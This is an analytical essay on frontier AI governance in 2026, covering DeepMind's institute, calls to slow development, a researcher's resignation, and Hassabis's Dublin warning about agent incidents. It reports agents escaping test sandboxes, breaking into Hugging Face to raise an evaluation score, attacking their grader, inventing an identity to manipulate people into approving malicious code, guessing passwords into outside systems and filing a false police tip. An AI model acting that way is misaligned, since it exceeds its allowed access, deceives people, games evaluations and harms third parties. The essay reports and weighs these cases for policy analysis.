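In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that people need visions of a good society, not only the goal of avoiding an apocalypse. Cave is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and co-directs the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. If AGI is going to transform society, he writes, "we must decide what transformations we want".

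Utopianism has a bad reputation, partly because several twentieth-century governments killed millions of people while promising a perfect society. Cave draws on that century's turmoil to propose a pragmatic version that combines hope with humility. He thinks AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. This is more modest than designing a society in detail, because people living in the same conditions can still choose different lives.

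The obvious objection to the word "we" is that it doesn't specify who decides. Gabriel raised this problem about AI in 2020. According to Huxiu, he argued that the hardest part of aligning an AI with human values is deciding who chooses them, and that a society whose members reasonably disagree shouldn't impose a single system of values on everybody. Cave's humility partly answers the objection, but it doesn't settle who makes the decisions when a handful of companies build the systems. The essay is also on the website of one of those companies, which makes it a slightly odd place to look for an answer.

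The essay is relevant to Hassabis's view of risk because he weighs the danger of AGI against "radical abundance", and that comparison works only if abundance would make people's lives much better. The same assumption determines how much risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts. Anyone who wants to justify taking the risk therefore has to explain what the wealth would be for. Cave's question comes before any estimate of p(doom), and far fewer people are working on it.

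### Later essays

The institute published six more essays by 29 October 2026:

- *The case for global benefit from AI*, on a theme that Curi had listed among the launch topics as "global access".
- *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, on AGI as a society of many agents (24 September).
- *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*, on groups of AI agents.
- *Bending the Curve of Discovery*, on AI in science today and tomorrow.
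- *What is work for?*, on wellbeing and the value of work once AGI exists.
- *The Economics of Intelligence*, on when AGI would transform the economy (29 October).

Two of these complicate what the directors wrote at the launch. In one, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. They compare this with earlier transitions in evolution, such as the emergence of multicellular organisms, and conclude that people must learn to govern networks of agents and live within them.

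Eight days earlier, Manyika had signed the launch essay, which defines AGI as a system. A group of agents is also a system, so the two views are compatible, but the difference matters for safety. Hassabis's standards body would test one model at a time before its release. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack alone might pass, but several copies might carry one out together, with one looking for weaknesses, another writing the code and a third correcting the mistakes. If Bratton and colleagues are right, the testers would also have to examine groups of agents, without knowing in advance which groups people would assemble.

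In the October essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They set out to explain when advances in AI would change markets, wages and organisations. In a note on the project, Imas observes that AI agents have improved exponentially while the wider economy seems almost unchanged. He thinks part of the reason is that economists and engineers have been looking at single agents, when what matters is how intelligence works inside organisations that compete with each other.

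Imas and his co-authors distinguish competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, from coordination, which is the ability of agents to cooperate. Most benchmarks don't measure coordination. Either could cross a threshold without the other. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for AI that is both "supercompetent" and "supercooperative".

Coordination matters because it limits how large a company can grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying the work on the market. People are expensive to coordinate because the number of possible pairs of colleagues grows much faster than the team, from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred. If AI agents could cooperate at very little cost, they would break what Imas calls the "Coasian ceiling", and companies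 might become far larger than any today.

He concludes that researchers should track coordination between agents more closely, and that the effects of AI will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. The second point strengthens the case for a negative income tax. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, so it does nothing for a worker who keeps the job at half the pay. A negative income tax would pay that worker as soon as their wages fell below the threshold.

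The essay also gives Legg a second way to think about AGI. The launch essay compares a system with the human brain, while Imas says that he and his co-authors define thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how they transform the economy. A system could reach one milestone years before the other. So the institute has begun to produce the disagreements its directors promised, although so far they are mild and among colleagues.

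### Influence without authority

The disclaimer makes explicit that an essay on the institute's site can't bind Google or anyone else. It also gives authors some freedom, because employees who don't speak for the company could recommend things its executives would refuse to do. But the institute hasn't said what would happen if an employee did so.

Most coverage described the institute without judging it, and 24matins welcomed the move from broad warnings to specific proposals. The case against the institute therefore has to rest mainly on its structure and on Google's record. All three directors work for a company that has strong reasons to want AGI, and one of them decides what to publish. The directors answer that contributors will disagree and that the essays are only a start. That would be a good answer if the institute regularly published people who thought Google was making a serious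 mistake.

A forum can be biased even if every essay it publishes is sound, because bias can also affect the choice of subjects. None of the institute's first eleven titles is about military AI, the market power of the AI companies, or whether anyone should build AGI. Titles are an imperfect guide to what essays cover, and an economist writing about democratic power may well discuss the power of companies. Still, an outside critic would probably start with these subjects.

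Military AI is the clearest example of how hard it is to restrain Google. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the deal ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology. Huxiu reports that Google has since agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. An essay is unlikely to hold the company back if a condition of the original deal couldn't. Hassabis concedes that fierce commercial competition has kept AI from developing as he had planned, with developers weighing each step more carefully.

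Gabriel's career gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that people on a company's payroll can identify real problems early and that the company sometimes listens. In 2021, his team at DeepMind warned that large language models could spread bias and misinformation, infringe copyright and lead people to trust them as though they were human. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and Huxiu judges that events have confirmed these concerns. He later described flattery by chatbots as a form of "social reward hijacking", in which a system that seeks users' approval learns to praise them because that is the easiest way to get it. That work influenced how Google trains Gemini.

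But Google gives up relatively little by reducing flattery. The company joined the race once ChatGPT had succeeded, despite the warnings of 2021. Hassabis described that period as wartime, and Google moved its own language-model researchers into DeepMind, where there was less freedom to do pure research than before. An internal critic seems most likely to succeed when its advice requires little sacrifice. The institute would face a much harder test if it advised Google to accept a long delay or give up a profitable architecture.

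Hassabis's plan for testing models went from an essay into policy because he was a chief executive whom officials and the heads of other laboratories wanted to hear. The institute gave the plan a permanent place of publication when it republished it in September, but rival companies had already taken it up by then. An unknown author with an equally good idea would get the same place to publish, but not Hassabis's access to officials and laboratory heads.

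The institute's authors work beside people who see unreleased models, so they could publish things that outside think tanks can't. Cotra complains that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others could verify or disprove. Google DeepMind's researchers could make such claims by reporting, for example, how often a Gemini agent evaded its restrictions in a defined set of tests, and what result would persuade them to delay a release. An essay like that would give the public specific claims to check, but it would need Google's permission.

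### Comparable bodies

DeepMind announced a similar effort in October 2017. DeepMind Ethics & Society was a unit to study the wider consequences of AI with experts from the humanities, the social sciences and civil society. DeepMind (2017) said it would both fund and conduct research. The unit had outside fellows, whom the company called independent thinkers, and principles that DeepMind had written with the fellows and other academics to guarantee rigour, transparency and accountability.

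The company still chose the fellows and paid for the work, so the earlier unit wasn't strictly independent. But critics could at least hold DeepMind to its published principles. On paper, the 2017 arrangements were stronger than those of the new institute, whose home page lists no outside advisers and has only a disclaimer about what Google isn't responsible for.

Anthropic also publishes research under the name of an institute, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses that work to argue for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) contends that governments are moving far too slowly for a technology that may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". To show how fast AI has improved, he says that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, and he links to the institute's publication on self-improving AI.

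That doesn't make the claim false, and most of the relevant data is available only to people inside the laboratories. But readers who can't inspect it have to trust a company with a stake in the conclusion, much as they do when DeepMind's economists write about taxing the gains from AI. Anthropic also hedges in its economic work, presenting some policies as ideas that "their advocates argue merit consideration". Like Google's disclaimer, this wording doesn't commit the company to a position.

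## The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, four days before the DeepMind Institute opened, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. Hassabis publicly supported him. Two days later, a safety researcher who had just left Google DeepMind warned that AI could kill everyone. Hassabis had long accepted that there was some risk of disaster and recommended caution, but it was unclear that week how much caution he and Google would accept.

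### What Amodei asked for

Support for a slowdown had been growing since early summer. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI held that democratic governments should make the rules. In July, more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that circulated among staff at the leading laboratories. It warned that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, among the signatories.

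The subject became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had also paused training after its agents acted against instructions. A commentator who posts as Roon asked the companies to pause training "proactively" next time.

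In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, he fears a worse version of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. That attack did little damage, but he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

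Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly but says he doesn't want training to halt. He believes an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

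Amodei had changed his mind about a slowdown. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, recalls that in January Amodei considered one basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel also calls Anthropic's commitment modest. In September the company promised only to admit the evaluators, which would help outsiders verify a slowdown but didn't itself slow development.

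Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, was harsher. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. He also says that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish banks. The point about punishment is stronger than the one about Amodei's motives, which don't affect whether slowing down is a good idea, because an evaluator who can't impose a penalty can only report what a company does.

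Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

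### How Hassabis and Legg responded

Hassabis replied on X within about a day. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" for this crucial moment.

Reports that Hassabis agreed with Amodei are accurate, but his quoted words don't commit Google to anything. Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, but Hassabis is not on record making a similar promise. His July plan had already included a possible coordinated slowdown, so he could endorse that direction without changing his position.

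Legg was more guarded. Constantin reports that Legg told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and called Amodei's proposal "interesting directionally" and worth considering. Constantin describes the proposal as a call to slow frontier releases. That is narrower than what Amodei wrote, because Amodei was worried about AI building its successors, which would happen before release.

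Hassabis had reportedly gone further in January, though only hypothetically. In an interview at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so, and repeated his long-held hope that scientists would take the last steps to AGI together, in a collaboration like CERN.

Hassabis's January answer is consistent with his September post, but he may never have to act on it, because a single company or country could keep its condition from being met by refusing. By 13 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed a slower pace, at least in words, so a condition limited to the leading American laboratories would have been much closer to being met. Hassabis hasn't said whether their agreement would be enough for him.

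### Bilal Chughtai's resignation

Bilal Chughtai announced his departure from Google DeepMind on X and LinkedIn on Monday 14 September, though some accounts give 15 September, when the press picked it up. He had worked there on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that he had watched AI develop from inside Google, was very worried about where it was heading by default and sincerely believed it could kill everyone.

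Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reports Chughtai's concern that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. A second DeepMind researcher, Josh Engels, also resigned and said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) adds that Chughtai wanted a coordinated global slowdown.

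Google had not responded to a request for comment when the first reports appeared, and Hassabis is not known to have replied publicly. His post about Amodei came before the resignation, and the institute had been in preparation since the summer, so neither was an answer to Chughtai.

Chughtai's view of the danger isn't obviously different from Hassabis's. He said AI could cause extinction, not that it would, and he remained optimistic that people could still develop it safely. The two men could give the same probability of disaster and still disagree about whether someone worried about AI should work at a company building it. Chughtai's resignation is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but better evidence that at least one safety specialist with inside knowledge thought the company's default course was too dangerous. According to 凤凰网, his LinkedIn profile listed his new employer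 as BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety.

### The case for slowing down alone

Hassabis has called the risk "probably non-negligible". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a company that trains a more powerful model before it knows how to control it may be increasing the risk to billions of people who never agreed to it. On this argument, the company should slow down or stop even if its competitors don't.

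What matters is how much one company's restraint would change the risk, since the total could be high even if that company's share were tiny. Suppose that two laboratories must each choose between racing and slowing down, and that the chance of disaster is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. A lead is worth $500 billion, and falling behind costs the same amount. Each laboratory would lose its entire value of $2 trillion in a disaster. With these invented figures, laboratory A can expect the following results, in billions of dollars:

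| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | −40 | −620 |
| **A races** | +380 | −200 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each ends up with −200, although each would have had −40 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios made in July. An enforceable agreement to slow down would leave both better off.

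But the dilemma arises only because each laboratory ignores the losses to everyone else. A's decision to race adds four percentage points to the risk. If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each, that is an expected loss of $320 trillion, or 640 times the value of the lead. If A cared about that loss, it would slow down even while B raced. Commercial cost may explain why a company won't slow down alone, but it is a poor justification for a company that claims to be working for humanity.

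### Would rivals simply continue?

A better defence is that one company's restraint wouldn't reduce the risk. In the example, A's restraint lowers the risk by four points whatever B does. In reality, B might hire A's researchers, win its customers and reach the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. The risk could even rise if A had been the more careful of the two.

This defence assumes that a competitor would quickly take the company's place and be no more careful. Quick replacement is plausible. In Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Google stopped completely, the others would probably soon reach the point it had been approaching.

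But the same figures make a short delay easier to defend. A company six months ahead of Chinese developers could spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead. Leading companies also speed up the rest of the field, as Amodei admits, so a leader that slows down may slow some of its followers. At least some companies are wrong if they all consider themselves the careful one.

One company's voluntary example may also move a competitor part of the way. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the day Anthropic made its own promise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

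China is the hardest case for any plan that relies on others following an example. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think both the United States and China must take part for a pause to work, and they see Anthropic's campaign as a way to strengthen its market position. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic said a pause would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

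A developer can also promise to slow down if certain conditions are met. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the relevant work, and that other developers should do the same once notified. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, participation is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Hassabis could turn his January answer into such a commitment by naming the companies that would have to join and the test result that would trigger a pause.

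### Would a slowdown hurt safety research or delay cures?

Some safety research needs powerful models. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares using those models to study today's problems with learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A company that stopped training for years might likewise be studying systems that had little in common with its competitors' latest models.

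This is a good argument against a long stop by one company, but it does little to support the present pace. Researchers can keep studying a powerful model while the company postpones the next one, and Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for understanding what can go wrong. The argument would justify moving on quickly only if researchers were running out of useful work on existing models, or if the next generation would teach them enough to outweigh its added danger.

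People could also die because of a delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. This argument holds only if faster progress in general AI leads to cures sooner and one company's delay would hold those cures up. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold can keep helping even if a company postpones its next general model, though perhaps not as much as AGI would.

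This argument also conflicts with the claim that rivals would continue. If competitors would reach the same capabilities almost as soon, they would also produce most of the cures, so few people would die because Google paused. If a pause by Google would delay cures substantially, Google must substantially affect the pace of AI, and its restraint could reduce the danger too. A developer can't rely fully on both arguments, though it can rely partly on both, since its competitors might be good at building hacking agents and bad at biology.

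The arguments against one company slowing down alone therefore apply much more strongly to an indefinite stop than to a delay of weeks or months. An indefinite stop would probably give up most of the company's influence without stopping the technology. A short delay gives up little influence and could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the risk is quite low, provided the company uses the time to make its systems safer.

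### The antitrust suit

A coordinated slowdown carries legal risk for AI companies. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Such an agreement could harm customers because they would pay for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition, much as if carmakers agreed to postpone better engines.

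The plaintiffs would generally have to prove that the companies had made an agreement. Similar public statements by several executives aren't enough by themselves, and Hassabis's post left the details open. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about a meeting on safety. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult, and he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

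*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since competitors could use a meeting about safety to fix prices or keep out newcomers. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share test results and incident reports while forbidding them to discuss prices or release dates. It might still leave unclear whether companies could legally agree to slow down.

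The suit creates a problem for anyone who, like Hassabis in January, would pause only if others did, because the companies can't safely arrange a joint pause without the government's help. Each company can still decide independently to slow down, which is legally much simpler.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic made such a decision on 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut. Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed satisfactorily by January. The delay is closer to what Roon had asked for than the summer's pauses, which followed incidents.

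The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will now wait 14 days before using each new model to help improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That wait is short, but it applies directly to the process Amodei fears most.

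Six weeks is 6 to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, it would still have made about 1.8 times as much progress over a year as at its earlier pace. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

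The delay is still useful evidence about the cost of acting alone. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, Ortutay reports. The stock was volatile and may have risen for other reasons, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But the company evidently could announce a delay without its share price collapsing.

Google is not known to have announced any comparable delay by early December. It had joined the White House accord and was helping to plan the industry's standards body, but neither required it to postpone training. The closest step it took on its own was probably a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). This method could help with the undisclosed tests that Hassabis wants, but Google announced the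 pilot on 27 August, before Amodei's call, and it does not address the pace of development.

There is also no sign that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google held it back for safety. If Google wanted to act on the direction Hassabis endorsed, the 14-day wait would probably be the easiest of Anthropic's measures to copy, because it needn't delay a product release and doesn't require an agreement with a competitor.

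## The October 2026 warning in Dublin

On 14 October 2026, a month after he backed the direction of Amodei's plan, Hassabis spoke in Dublin at the International AI Summit, which the Irish government organised as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union. He called the year's hacking incidents by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said the incidents hadn't been major, because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", but could become so "looking into next year and the next couple years" unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems.

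The news agency AFP summarised this as a warning of "serious incidents" within one or two years, in a report that CR Hoy carried in Spanish as *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026). In both accounts, he says that such incidents could happen, not that they will.

Hassabis had used the image in May, when he told Axios that Anthropic's Mythos model, which had caught governments and businesses unprepared, was "a good warning shot across the bow". He also described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. By October he had moved from worrying about what a new model could do to talking about things that agents had already done.

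### What the agents did

He doesn't name particular cases in his quoted remarks, but several had been in the news. *谷歌首席科学家警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes the main ones.

The best known is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet to reach Hugging Face, and accessed a limited amount of non-public data.

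Anthropic disclosed three similar cases the same month, which it found by reviewing records of old cybersecurity evaluations. Its model, Claude, had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. It also invented an online identity and tried to manipulate people into approving malicious code.

Google had a similar case in May, when a company called Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini found public information online, guessed login details and entered three websites that it wrongly treated as part of the test. On one of them, it kept guessing passwords until it got into a protected system. The story came out on 18 September, two days after the DeepMind Institute opened with an essay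 that placed loss of control in the future. AFP's account of the Dublin speech mentions escapes only by other companies' models. Gemini's belonged among them whether or not Hassabis brought it up on stage, and he was still running the laboratory when it happened.

Another case became public four days before the summit. Anthropic had asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with instructions that ruled out some actions but didn't mention submitting forms. Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The site's spam filter caught it, so no detective spent time on it. At the start of October, Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) had also reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack government websites.

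### How much a small incident can prove

Safety engineers study near misses because they happen more often than disasters and frequently have the same causes. Suppose agents get out of bounds n times a year, and each time there is a probability q that the result is serious. If the cases are independent, the probability of at least one serious incident in the year is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With ten cases and a q of 1%, this is about 10%. If wider use doubles the number of cases and more capable agents raise q to 5%, it rises to about 64%. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is essentially Hassabis's. He thinks q is low only because the agents are still weak.

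The number of cases is hard to estimate. Anthropic found its three only when it looked, so other companies may have had unnoticed cases. But most of the known cases come from tests in which people had asked a model to hack something, and such cases may be much rarer among agents doing ordinary office work.

Extending the calculation to extinction would be a mistake. To end civilization, an agent would have to keep going while people tried to stop it and do damage that nobody could contain. The agents of 2026 did neither. They went much too far with tasks that testers had given them, and as far as anyone knows, operators who noticed could have stopped them.

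The incidents should therefore change an estimate of extinction only a little. Roughly the same incidents would be expected early on both in a future that ends badly and in one where developers learn from their mistakes. If someone starts at 5% and thinks the incidents are 1.2 times as likely in the future that ends badly, their estimate rises to about 6%. The same incidents could reasonably double or triple that person's estimate of a serious accident by 2028.

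### Are such warnings exaggerated?

President Trump thought so in September. Sceptics can also point to Hassabis's statement to Axios in May that he had chosen his words to provoke more urgency.

The cause of the incidents provides a stronger argument for scepticism. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reports that Google's cases stemmed from the same defects in the testing environment that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On this view, the companies had set up their tests badly, and models instructed to hack attacked whatever they could reach. Yicai also cautions that the cases don't show that AI can already carry out attacks beyond anyone's control.

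This explains Gemini's behaviour quite well, since a human security tester with the wrong list of targets might have broken into the same three websites. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's agents, which had to defeat a control, and for the Claude model that invented an identity to deceive people. A faulty test environment gives a model the opportunity to do such things, but it doesn't explain why the model does them.

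The shared defect isn't very reassuring either. Four of the world's richest AI developers failed at a fairly basic precaution, and they will soon have to contain much more capable models. A serious accident doesn't require a rebellion, so Hassabis's warning still holds even though the sceptics are probably right that these agents weren't rebelling.

### His remedies

Hassabis's most specific suggestion was that developers should probably test new models first in sandboxes with no internet connection. This would have prevented most of the known cases, and it is inexpensive. But testers can't learn how an agent behaves on the open internet without eventually giving it access, and offline testing gives no protection once customers are using the model.

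He also wanted the industry to learn from older dangerous technologies. The unattributed comparison in the Irish Times headline *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) was his. The News International and Yicai both report him saying there was a lot of work to do to bring over ideas from biology and the nuclear sector.

He isn't quoted on which ideas he meant, though there are obvious candidates. Biological laboratories work at one of four containment levels, depending on how dangerous the organism is. Nuclear plants have several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, so that one failure doesn't release radiation. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million.

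Independent barriers are hard to build for AI. The same defect affected four companies' tests, and an agent that learns to get past one barrier may use the same trick on the next. If whatever defeats the first barrier always defeats the other two, three barriers are no better than one, and the failure rate is still one in a hundred. Unlike uranium, an AI agent can also look for weak points in its containment. A developer that copied the nuclear industry's layers would have to make them different enough that no single method could defeat them all.

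Hassabis said that developers and governments had to balance controlling AI with seizing its opportunities. He thought the need for an international body was obvious, but he wanted rules that left room for innovation. He said certification should be "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and able to change quickly with the technology. This is close to his July plan, except that in front of a European audience he put more weight on the international stage.

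Proportionate rules require someone to estimate the risk. Testers can do this for hacking by counting how often a model leaves its sandbox and recording what it does next, but they have nothing similar to count for the end of civilization. A regulator following his principle would probably write detailed rules about the risks it could measure and very little about the one that made him call for caution.

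### Brad Smith and the other speakers

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the morning's keynote. He agreed with Hassabis about the danger and was blunter about the law. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said rogue behaviour by AI had made 2026 a "sobering year" and that safety legislation had to catch up with innovation. "No company or technology should be above the law," he said. He wanted regulation to be balanced, but told his own industry to get over its allergy to being regulated.

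Smith had been making this case all week. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted global regulation with emergency brakes and incident reports. The brakes would let people slow or shut down an AI system, especially one that controls critical infrastructure.

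Incident reports might do more good than a brake. A brake is useful after release, when an offline sandbox no longer helps, but somebody has to know there is a reason to use it, and Anthropic learned of its three cases from old records. If Google or Irregular had noticed what Gemini did in May and been obliged to tell other developers at once, those developers could have checked their own test environments for the same defect two months before the July disclosures.

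Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the sharpest criticism. She told reporters that competition was so intense that none of the companies seemed to be spending enough time and resources on testing their models. CR Hoy reports that the EU had asked all the main AI companies what safety measures they had. The Commission had gained new powers under the EU's AI Act in August. Yicai puts the maximum fine for a frontier laboratory at 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, a penalty that a voluntary American standards body could not impose.

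Carolan (2026), in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, writes that industry executives dominated the agenda, while protesters outside objected to the lack of independent or critical voices. The organisers had added one union representative in the weeks before the event. The official theme was Europe's competitiveness, and the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, urged critics of AI to focus on its positives. Hassabis's warning at least departed from that optimistic message. But Google and Microsoft executives have a commercial interest in AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the remedies they prefer are strong enough.

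### Checking the forecast in October 2028

The Dublin warning is much more informative than "non-zero" because it specifies a kind of event (serious incidents caused by AI agents), a period (one or two years) and a condition (that companies and governments don't do more about security). By October 2028, people will be able to see whether agents have caused a serious incident, whereas nobody can ever show that the probability of doom was zero.

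The condition complicates the check:

| | Serious incident by October 2028 | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Security improves little** | supports the warning | counts against it |
| **Security improves a lot** | suggests he underestimated the danger | leaves the warning untested |

Both sides would need to agree in advance on what "serious" means. In 2025, Hassabis gave an attack on energy or water supplies as his example of a catastrophe, so an incident could reasonably count as serious if an agent exceeded its instructions and cut off power, water or hospital care, or did more than $1 billion in damage. Another break-in during a test that exposed a little private data shouldn't count, because he had already classed such cases as minor.

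The word "could" also fits a wide range of probabilities. Suppose Hassabis thought a serious incident was 80% likely without better security, and a sceptic thought it was 10% likely. If security improved little, two years without a serious incident would be 4.5 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on his. If he meant only 20%, those two years would hardly count against him. As with p(doom), a figure would have made the claim easier to judge, and the objection about false precision is weaker here because there are recent incidents to reason from.

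Google's security researchers, rather than Hassabis, provided some evidence within five weeks. On 16 November they announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes a system called exploit_agent that the researchers found on an exposed server. It examined software updates to identify the weaknesses developers had just fixed, wrote attacks on those weaknesses, and tried them on computers whose owners hadn't yet installed the update. It didn't need a hacker to direct each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, though Google didn't say how many organisations the system had broken into.

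This harm is real and growing, but it is only partly relevant to the forecast. Whoever ran exploit_agent wanted it to attack people, so this was misuse, whereas the incidents Hassabis called warning shots involved loss of control. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, added that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws "with much greater speed and scale". Ordinary precautions such as installing updates promptly would still stop many of these attacks.

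Hassabis's October range for AGI also begins in late 2028. If he is right about both, the first AGI could arrive at about the time the world finds out whether it heeded the warning shots.
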